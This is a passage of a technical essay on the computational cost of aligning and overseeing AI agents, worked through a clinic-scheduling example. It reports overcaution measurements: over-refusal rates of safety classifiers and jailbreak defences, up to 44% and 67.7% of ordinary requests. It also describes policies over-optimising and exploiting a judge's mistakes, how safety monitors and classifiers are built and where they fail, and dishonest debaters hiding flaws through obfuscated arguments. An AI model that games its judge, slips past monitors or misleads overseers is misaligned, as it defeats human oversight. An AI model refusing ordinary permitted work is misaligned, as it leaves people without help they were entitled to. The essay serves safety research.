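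### Moving the judge into training

Developers can also train a policy on the judge's scores and then run the policy without the judge. This spreads the computation used for judging over the policy's later uses and, in the cost model, moves it from v to L.

A good filter weakens the case for amortisation. If training the clinic's policy takes a million judgements, it uses ten million units of computation. An agent that would otherwise judge every candidate saves 10,000 units per decision, so it saves as much computation as the training used after 1,000 decisions, or ten days at 3,000 bookings a month. An agent that already uses the two-stage filter saves only 300 units per decision, so it needs about 33,000 decisions, or eleven months.

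The experiments show that policies do learn a judge's standards. Ye and colleagues' health model improved its score on the hard questions from 0.147 to 0.500, with no judge choosing among its drafts. Xie and colleagues' science model also improved, from 33.5% to 38.8%, on a multiple-choice test it hadn't trained for. But the health model's answers grew longer during training until they reached the length limit, and they became less concise and less clear. Longer answers take more computation to write, which raises p at every decision and offsets some of the computation saved on judging.

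Amortisation can fail in new situations. A policy trained on face-to-face appointments has learned which timetables the judge rated highly, but it may not have learned what made them good. If the clinic introduces video calls, the judge could rate the new timetables, but the policy now runs without it. If the developers keep no other check, such as a safety classifier, the policy may get worse without anyone noticing.

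Judges also become less accurate on unfamiliar material, though not always by much. Xie and colleagues trained a small judge on science criteria and tested it on medical ones. It scored 0.718, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.782 for a judge trained on medical criteria.

### When training exploits the judge's mistakes

A policy can become worse even if nothing in the clinic changes, because training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score, including the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human opinion, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised answers against the proxies. As Aouad and colleagues recount, the true score first rose and then fell, with the rise following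 the square root of K, a measure of how far the answers had moved from the original model's. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxies led to higher true scores, while the size of the policy made little difference across the two sizes tested.

The 2022 work didn't produce a clear rule for how the result depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in a similar experiment. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the true scores, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy then chose the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest true score reached by a proxy's choices grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation, although a plain logarithm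 fitted almost as well in most tests.

Their theory also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in step with log M. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a K of about 5.9, and each further unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. An agent that optimises harder therefore needs exponentially more feedback to keep its proxy reliable. The slot-filling agent doesn't have this problem, because its score is its goal. If this guideline holds for tasks like the care agent's, the one-time cost L grows as the agent becomes better at optimising. The experiment is only indirect evidence for such tasks, because it tested choosing single answers, with another AI model as the standard.

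Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges during policy training. The policy wrote stories, and a larger model trained on readers' votes supplied the reference ratings. They compared judges that gave only a verdict with judges that reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

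Some policies also declined during training. With one reasoning judge, a policy's reference Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head contests, as in chess) peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. With reasoning judges of the same size, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps, a medium-sized one after 320, and the two smallest near the end, around 460. Policy size had little effect in the 2022 work, but here the larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner.

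Having the judge reason more therefore didn't reliably help, but using a larger judge did. Replacing a verdict-only judge of 4 billion parameters with one of 14 billion raised the peak rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1,488 to 1,719. However, the reference model was also a verdict-only judge from the same family, and may have been biased towards policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from each method, it chose those from the verdict-only method in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show that either method was better. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

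Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining helps less than the one before. If an agent keeps training, learning the goal therefore keeps requiring new feedback and more computation.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

A proxy can also be the better goal to give an agent. Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis studied this possibility from 2010 onwards as the optimal reward problem. As *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes it, an agent with limited reasoning may do its task badly if it optimises the reward it was given, so the designer looks for another reward that leads to better results. The designer still measures those results by the original goal:

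best reward = the R for which an agent pursuing R scores highest on the designer's own measure.

If an agent could plan perfectly, the designer's own measure would always be one of the best choices for R, but a limited agent may need a different R. Suppose the clinic's agent plans only a week ahead. A follow-up call uses a slot worth one point this week and prevents two missed appointments next month. The agent doesn't count next month's benefit, so it never makes the call. If the designer adds 1.5 points for each call, the agent makes the calls, and each one gives the clinic a net gain of one attended appointment.

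Limited computation can have the same effect. If the care agent has only 1,100 units of computation per decision and judges every candidate, it can consider 100 timetables, and the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations above a typical one. If it pursues only the proxy, it can consider 1,000. When the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with true value, the timetable it picks is on average 2.6 standard deviations above a typical one in true value. The agent therefore serves patients slightly better by ignoring the judge. With 11,000 units, judging every candidate is better again (3.2 compared with 3.1).

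The designer first has to find the better reward, which also takes computation, because testing a reward means observing how the agent behaves and judging the results by the original goal. Sorg and colleagues later studied when a limited agent should use its computation to improve its reward and when it should use it to plan its next action. In the clinic, the agent does best by combining the proxy with the judge. With 1,100 units, it can compare about 800 timetables using the proxy and then judge the top 20, for an average gain of about 3.1.

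## Planning inside limits

A clinic can also keep filled slots as the agent's goal but limit how the agent pursues it. For example, it might require the agent to keep the average wait under four weeks and leave two slots a day open for emergencies, while filling as many of the others as possible. Many proposals for making AI systems safe similarly have the system pursue a simple objective within limits that people accept, instead of maximising human values. Shanklin and colleagues' rule about desirable slots is one such limit.

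An agent that plans inside limits never has to work out what good care is, so it should need little extra computation if somebody can write the limits down and the agent can check them quickly. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) argue for keeping the limits separate from the objective. If developers mix moral requirements into the reward function, small changes to it can change the agent's behaviour a lot. The function also weighs things against each other that may not be comparable, such as a driver's time and a pedestrian's safety.

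### One more row in the calculation

A constrained MDP adds a second function, c, and a budget, b, to an ordinary MDP. The function c scores each action in each state on whatever people want to limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total of c is at most b.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can find this policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under conditions that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the numbers μ(s,a), which record how often the policy takes action a in state s. Later steps count for less, because each step multiplies everything after it by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. The agent solves:

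maximise Σ μ(s,a)·r(s,a)

subject to Σ μ(s′,a) = d(s′) + γ·Σ μ(s,a)·P(s′|s,a) for every state s′

and Σ μ(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ b, with no μ below zero.

Here r is the reward, d(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The second line ensures that the agent acts in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. The third line is the limit, and each further limit adds one line like it.

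For the small clinic with 20 states and 5 actions, the programme has 100 unknowns and 20 equations. Ten limits would add ten rows, which takes only a little more computation. A rule that forbids certain actions makes the problem smaller, because it sets their μ to zero.

The best policy may require the agent to choose at random. Suppose each patient turns up 80% of the time. An ordinary slot then averages 0.8 patients and a double-booked slot 1.6, but in 64% of double-booked slots both patients turn up and one has to wait. If the clinic accepts this in at most 16% of all its slots, the best policy is to double-book a quarter of the slots at random, which averages one patient per slot. This policy reaches the 16% limit because the agent gains nothing by staying below it.

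### Fixed choices and rules about history

People may object to random treatment. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But if the policy has to be deterministic, finding the best one is NP-hard, even with a single limit on an average.

In the double-booking example, suppose double-booking each slot brings a different gain and uses a different amount of the allowance. An agent that can randomise double-books slots in order of gain per unit of allowance, and double-books the last one only some of the time. Without randomisation, it must either always or never double-book each slot, so it has to find the best combination that fits. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. According to *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a limit that must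 hold at every moment makes planning NP-complete even with one state and two actions, which here could be single-booking and double-booking.

Knapsack problems are often manageable in practice. If the allowance is 120 minutes of extra waiting and each double-booking uses a whole number of minutes, an exact method takes about 3,600 steps for 30 slots, even though there are a billion combinations. McMahan's algorithm extends this kind of saving to constrained MDPs. It finds the lowest cost at which the agent can reach each level of reward, rounding the reward levels to limit their number. The algorithm produces a policy that obeys the limit and comes as close as desired to the best reward, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

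The algorithm doesn't cover every kind of limit. It is NP-hard to find any deterministic policy that meets a limit on the probability of a bad outcome, such as "at least a 95% chance that nobody waits more than four weeks". It is also NP-hard to find one that meets two or more limits that must each hold at every moment. A clinic might well want several such guarantees, so it may have to settle for limits on averages and accept some randomness.

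Rules about the order of events can take far more computation. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express "whenever a patient reports a worrying symptom, a nurse eventually calls". *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) proves that planning for goals in this language is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) proves that deciding whether an MDP has a policy that is certain to obey such a rule is also 2EXPTIME-hard.

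Some problems in 2EXPTIME provably take more than polynomial time, so this lower bound, unlike one based on NP-hardness, doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. But it applies to perfectly precise rules, so the difficulty doesn't come from human values being hard to specify. A clinic with a few short rules may never encounter it.

Rewording a rule can also help. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) shows that planning for goals that refer only to the past can be reduced to ordinary planning, with at most a polynomial increase in size. The clinic could replace its rule about nurses with "make no routine booking while a reported symptom is still waiting for a call". The agent then only has to keep a yes-or-no note for each patient and update it after each event. But if the agent lists every state separately, each note can double the length of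 the list.

### How much learning a limit requires

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. If it has to learn them, the amount of data it needs depends on how strictly it must comply. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that can try any action in any state of a simulator. Without a limit, such an agent needs about

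SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples

to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best. They proved that this many is also enough with a limit, provided the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the agent needs about

SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples.

Here ζ is the slack, the gap between the budget and the lowest total cost any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in the worst case. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the extra factor for strict compliance, 1/((1−γ)²ζ²). The table shows this factor for γ = 0.9, where the slack can be at most 10. The last column applies the formula to the small clinic with ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

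| Slack | Extra factor for strict compliance | Samples, small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

The factor is large because a small error in estimating a policy's cost can lead to a large loss of reward. If the agent slightly overestimates the cost of the best policy, it rejects that policy as over the limit and may have to use a much worse one. To keep the loss of reward below ε, it has to know costs to within about ε(1−γ)ζ, where ζ is the slack. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, that is about ε/10, which takes a hundred times as many samples as estimating costs to within ε.

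The extra samples therefore improve reward more than compliance. Suppose the clinic sets a budget 0.1 below its real one and uses the tolerant method with ε = 0.1. The resulting policy never exceeds the real budget, and learning it takes no more data than usual. But the lower budget may rule out good policies. With a slack of 1, the agent could meet it by following the best permitted policy 90% of the time and the lowest-cost policy the other 10%, losing at most one point of a total reward of up to ten. The shortfall is then at most 1.1, compared with 0.1 for the strict method. A clinic that can accept that loss doesn't need the hundredfold increase in data.

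The computation also grows. In Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm, the agent gives the limited quantity a weight, adds the weighted quantity to the reward, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, and adjusts the weight according to whether the solution met the limit. After many rounds, it picks one of the solutions at random. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and a slack of 1, the proof uses on the order of 10,000 rounds for tolerant compliance and a million for strict compliance. These numbers come from the proof technique, since the linear programme could solve the same estimated model without repeated rounds.

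Most agents don't have a simulator that can start from any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that the same pattern holds for an agent that learns from whole episodes of H steps. If small violations are allowed, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as without a limit. Strict compliance takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which is H²/ζ² times as many. For ten-step episodes and a slack of 1, the factor is again 100. In both settings, strict compliance means that the final policy stays within the limit on average. The agent may break the limit while it is learning, and a single run may still exceed it afterwards.

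A realistic account of acceptable care would include many limits. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator results to d limits. Its algorithm needs d times as many samples under tolerant compliance and d³ times as many under strict compliance, so ten limits multiply the number by 10 or 1,000. These are upper bounds, and better methods may exist. For tolerant compliance, the paper cites an earlier method whose sample requirement grows only with the logarithm of d, but grows with S² rather than S.

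Clinics run indefinitely, so it may be more natural to limit a long-run average than a discounted total. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found that strict compliance then multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ², where ζ is the slack between the limit and the best any policy can achieve. They also proved that this factor is unavoidable. If at least 90% of patients must be seen within two weeks and the best any policy can manage is 95%, ζ is 0.05, so strict compliance takes about 400 times as much data.

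All this learning belongs to L in the cost model, so the computation it requires declines over time unless the clinic changes. The agent knows its objective and limits from the start, so none of these results includes the extra factor of S that an agent may need to prepare for any possible goal.

### Blocking actions as they come

Developers can also enforce a limit from outside the agent, with a filter called a shield. In its basic form, a shield works as follows:

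1. Before the agent starts, a program uses a model of the environment to calculate how risky each action is in each state.
2. Each time the agent chooses an action, the shield looks up its risk.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield replaces it with a permitted one.

Some shields instead give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) do this during training. Most of the computation happens once, in the first step, and after that the shield only reads a table. Shielding can also make learning easier. In one test, the shield kept the agent away from an adversary, so the agent didn't have to learn to avoid it by trial and error.

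The table can become very large, though. For a calendar with 30 slots and five possible actions, it needs about 5.4 billion yes-or-no entries, or 670 megabytes, and each additional slot doubles its size.

If the rule is that something must never happen, a shield of this kind makes any agent safe within the model and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. But many events, such as a patient having to wait too long, could happen whatever the agent does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people accept a bad outcome with some probability, no shield can always have both properties.

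Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be busy or quiet. On either kind of day, the agent could overbook so heavily that someone is certain to wait too long, and the clinic accepts up to a 50% chance of that. An agent that overbooks on only one kind of day complies, but one that overbooks on both doesn't. When the agent tries to overbook on a busy day, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on a quiet day. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that overbooks only on busy days and therefore complies. If it allows overbooking on both kinds of day, it fails to stop an agent that exceeds the limit.

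Heck and colleagues describe several compromises, including optimistic and pessimistic shields. An optimistic shield works as if the agent would have acted safely elsewhere, and intervenes only when the observed risk exceeds the threshold. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield guarantees safety by treating everything it hasn't observed as the worst case, but in experiments it permitted only the actions that a never-allow-it shield would. Both shields must go back over the episode's history at each decision. This takes computation proportional to the length of that history times the number of actions and states, or about 1,000 operations after ten steps in the small clinic.

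A third type of shield starts out strict and learns from records of what agents have tried to do, adding a permission only if the shield remains safe with it. It allows more than the pessimistic shield, but each decision takes computation proportional to the number of records it uses. With 10,000 records, the same decision in the small clinic would take about 500,000 operations.

Shields also take human work. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts write a shield as a short program and prove in advance that it is safe. In one example, a train may accelerate only if it would still have room to brake before the end of its permitted track. As the train learns how well its brakes work, the shield allows it to go closer to that end. All the safety analysis happens before the agent starts, but it relies on the experts' knowledge. They could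 state in one line that the train must not pass the end of its permitted track, whereas a shield for the care agent would need somebody to define the states in which it had treated a patient badly.

### What obeying the limits gives up

An agent that plans within limits may need hardly any extra computation and still achieve much less of its objective. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the "price of morality" and define it as the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy and the best policy that obeys the moral rules.

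A simulated self-driving car had the objective of reaching its destination quickly. For three trips, the table shows how much value the limits removed, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without them.

| Limits on the car | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also slow down when there are many pedestrians | 21% | 22% | 28% |
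| Avoid careless or needlessly slow driving, with some lapses allowed | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Drive only as cautious example drivers do | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places, as other examples do | 41% | 94% | 30% |

The second and fourth rows have the same price but require different amounts of checking. Svegliato and colleagues give formulas for how many operations it takes to check a policy against each type of rule. For an MDP the size of the small clinic, checking two forbidden states takes at most 400 operations, while comparing every action with ten examples of ten steps each takes up to 30,100. All these rules fit into the linear programme, so the agent can plan efficiently with any of them.

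More computation wouldn't lower the price of morality, because the car already follows the best permitted policy. By contrast, a care agent that finds worse timetables because judging them takes too long would do better on a faster machine. The price of morality also leaves out the benefits of the limits. On the second trip, the 94% includes the passenger's extra time but not the benefit to students of less traffic near their school.

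### Who states the limits

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a set of moral requirements for the car in two ways. Stating them as limits took 24 minutes on average, while building them into the reward function took 45. All the policies based on limits were as fast as the requirements allowed, while most of the others broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. One requirement allowed a certain kind of fast driving at most once per trip on average, and every policy based on limits used that allowance in full.

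The experts received precise requirements, so the 24 minutes don't include time spent deciding what the car should be allowed to do. For the clinic, deciding what to allow is most of the work. "No patient should wait unreasonably long" can't be a row in a linear programme until somebody replaces "unreasonably long" with a number. Four weeks may be fine for a check-up but dangerous for a patient with a suspicious lump, so the clinic needs more categories, more limits and regular revisions. Svegliato and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep consulting the people affected. They also mention a car whose rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife, and careful planning within those rules would not protect animals.

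If people leave a limit vague, the agent has to interpret it, so it needs extra computation for evaluation again. Even a simple-sounding limit, such as "cause no harm", can require a lot of computation. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines a plan as harmless if every harm in its final outcome would still occur whichever of its actions were removed. The agent has to test removing actions in combination, because two actions may each be enough to cause the same harm. If a call and a letter would each have frightened a patient into staying at home, removing either one alone changes nothing. A plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations. If the agent must also prevent avoidable harm, it has to consider every other plan it might have followed.

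A vague limit may still take less computation to apply than a vague goal, because the agent only needs to know whether a timetable is acceptable, not how good it is. It can rank its 1,000 timetables by predicted attendance and run the ten-unit judge on each, starting from the top, until it finds an acceptable one. If one timetable in ten is acceptable, this takes about ten judgements, or 100 units, and the overhead ratio is 1.1. If one in a hundred is acceptable, the ratio is about 2. The ratio would be higher if the fullest timetables were less likely than others to be acceptable, which is plausible when they are full because of overbooking.

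The judge's mistakes also matter more when few timetables are acceptable. If only 1% are acceptable, and the judge approves all of those and 5% of the rest, about five in six approved timetables will break the limit.

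## Checking an agent while it runs

The clinic has reason to keep checking the care agent after it starts work, because the judge wrongly approves some timetables. There is no complete definition of good care to test the agent against beforehand, and the clinic keeps meeting situations that its earlier tests didn't cover. The slot-filling agent makes mistakes too, but the clinic learns about them at the end of each day by counting the patients who came.

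A check uses computation and can delay the answer. It may also need a person's attention, and it sometimes blocks an acceptable request. The computation can be small because the clinic has to check only the timetable the agent chose, not all 1,000 it considered. A check of 100 units would add less than 1% to the care agent's 11,000 units per decision.

Human review time is harder to save. Spending five minutes on each of a department's 3,000 monthly bookings would take 250 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Reviewing a random one in twenty would take 12.5 hours, but if 30 bookings a month were bad, the reviewer would see none of them in about one month out of five.

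### Screening every exchange

Some of the best measurements of how much computation checking takes are for classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at the AI company Anthropic. Its developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. The constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, permits explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. The developers then train two smaller language models on the examples. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway, so users don't have to wait for a check of the finished answer.

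The two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from token prices and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. About 97% of the tokens the classifiers read were therefore input, and most of the overhead came from reading long inputs a second time.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, notes that this rise was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype, whose developers had put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic. In a department with 3,000 bookings a month, the prototype's rate would mean 1,320 refusals, while the 0.38-point rise would mean about 11 extra ones. If a receptionist needed ten minutes to sort out each refusal, the prototype's would take 220 hours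 a month and the 11 extra ones less than two. A check that uses little computation can therefore still create a lot of work for people.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that filters in two stages, like the care agent's proxy and judge. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while reading and writing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

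Cunningham and colleagues give this system a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5%, measured against the computation used by the previous generation of classifiers, which they set at 100. The 23.7% is a percentage of the main model's computation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the main model's computation, the new system adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The third column of the table applies the same conversion to the designs in between.

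| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Approximate addition to the model's cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

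The conversion is rough because the previous generation in this comparison used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 system and guarded a different model. In the third row, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one, but it read every exchange, while the larger one read only about 10% of them. The small classifier therefore used about 77% of the system's computation, and replacing it with a probe removed most of that computation.

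Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The improvement appears smaller in the table, where the drop is about a third from the previous generation's 0.073% by this measure. The system that uses the least computation also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. These rates include any justified refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals may be lower.

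### Checks that cost less and refuse more

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 other defences on small open models. Methods that run the model several times used the most computation. One of them, SmoothLLM, alters the request and samples repeated answers. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it made each answer take more than five times as long and use more than five times as much energy. With SmoothLLM, the model refused 1.6% of ordinary questions, the same as without any defence.

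A perplexity check is much simpler and rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It adds very little computation, but the same Llama model refused 42.9% of ordinary questions when it was used. LlamaGuard, a separate safety model that reads each answer, fell between the two methods. It raised refusals only to 2.8%, but its long instructions added many input tokens.

These results may not carry over from one model to another. With Self-Defend, which has the model examine the request before answering, Llama refused 4.4% of ordinary questions and a Mistral model refused 67.7%. Developers therefore have to measure their checks again each time they replace the main model, even if the checks stay the same.

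### Reading the rules before answering

A model can also do some of the checking itself, by reasoning about written rules before it answers. Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which trains models to do this. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a version that sorts requests into eight safety categories and attaches the written policy for each category. A strong model then reads the request and the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a second model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request without seeing the policy.

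A model trained this way recalls the rules, so they don't have to be included in every request, but it still writes out its reasoning each time. The added computation depends on the length of that reasoning. Sharma and colleagues also tested classifiers that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. On average, these wrote 233 tokens about the input and 250 about the answer, for a total of about 80% as many tokens as the answer itself. Each of those tokens takes as long to write as any other from the same model.

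*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) presents a shorter method. A reasoning model first tries to be as helpful as possible, then applies the safety rules near the end of its thinking, and finally checks its plan against all the rules. It does this in a single attempt, and the paper describes the added tokens as minimal.

Other systems give the written policy to a separate model when it does the checking. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal model of this kind and reports that in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation. That is an overhead of 19% relative to the other 84%, close to Anthropic's figure for 2025. OpenAI limits this overhead by using small, fast classifiers to select the material that the reasoning model needs to review.

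A model that reads its policy each time can follow a new rule as soon as somebody writes it, whereas a trained classifier needs new examples and more training. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. For the clinic, the choice depends on how often the rules change. If retraining a classifier takes a million units and reading the policy takes 100 units per decision, retraining uses less computation only if the rules stay the same for more than 10,000 decisions, or a little over three months at 3,000 bookings a month.

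### Checking work one could not do

All these checks assume that the checker can recognise a bad answer. But suppose the care agent proposes a new schedule for the whole year and supports it with an argument of a million small steps, some resting on judgements such as whether a symptom can wait. At a minute per step, a person would need more than 16,000 hours to read the argument.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s using interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weak "verifier" that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that a dishonest prover is unlikely to answer convincingly. But some of the strongest results need an exact mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front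 of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to find the mistake in a long argument, because the opposing model has an incentive to point it out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out how much effort this takes when honest debaters have limited computing power. Its simplest protocol works like a binary search. One debater states what the computation looks like halfway through, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat until one step remains. A million-step computation takes about 20 rounds. In a second version, the judge can question independent copies of each debater. The first debater writes out the whole argument, the second points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

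In the table, T is the number of steps in the full argument, S is the memory it needs, and l is the length of one question to a person. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Pointing to one step | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Pointing to one step, when human answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

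The last row allows for people giving different answers to the same question. K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to their answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most K points. The debater has to state how likely a person is to agree with each step. If the opponent objects, the judge checks that probability by asking many people.

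A constant number of judgements can still be very large. The protocol uses 192·d²·log 100 answers, where d is 150K, so for K = 1 it needs nearly 20 million answers about one disputed step. It needs this many because the judge has to detect an error of only 1 in 600 in the stated probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that make the proof work, and a practical system could use a much looser test. But the theorem doesn't show that a clinic would save any human time on an argument of a million steps.

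The debaters' work also depends on what T counts, which is the length of an argument detailed enough for a person to check every step. That argument may be much longer than the computation that produced the plan. Suppose the care agent finds its plan with 11,000 units, and the full argument takes a million steps of one unit each. Even without the logarithm, two debaters use two million units, about 180 times as much as the planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the debate to run every time the system is used, not only in training, but people judge only the training debates. At run time, the first model's answer stands unless the second finds a flaw. If the clinic debated only one plan in a hundred, it would still add an average of 20,000 units per decision.

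The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a complete argument exists that careful people could have checked. Under these assumptions, the honest debater beats even an opponent with unlimited computing power, or does so more often than not when human answers vary.

Later work counts how much of the debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to check a computation made of s elementary logical operations. For a million operations that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the operation the opponent disputes and three let the judge compare its result with its two inputs. They also proved that if an answer depends on all n bits of a problem, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits in any debate protocol of the kind they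 study, a minimum so low that it's hardly an obstacle. But counting bits leaves out most of what a human judge does. Someone asked whether a patient's symptom can wait, for example, needs to read the notes first. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

If the debaters could divide a question into parts and expand only the part in dispute, they wouldn't need to write out the full argument. But a dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is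 false but can't say which, and so loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
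3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen claim, until they reach a question that a person can answer directly.

The prover earns points only when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. After another such round, the error is about one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

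An honest estimator therefore doesn't have to solve a problem that the dishonest prover couldn't. It still does more work than the prover, by a factor that depends heavily on q, the number of claims in each round. The upper limit for a whole debate is about q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η² calls to the prover's model, where n is the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the tolerated error. The factor q·2^(3q) is 1,536 for three claims and about 11 billion for ten. The method therefore takes less computation than writing out the full argument only when each round has few claims and the argument is extremely long.

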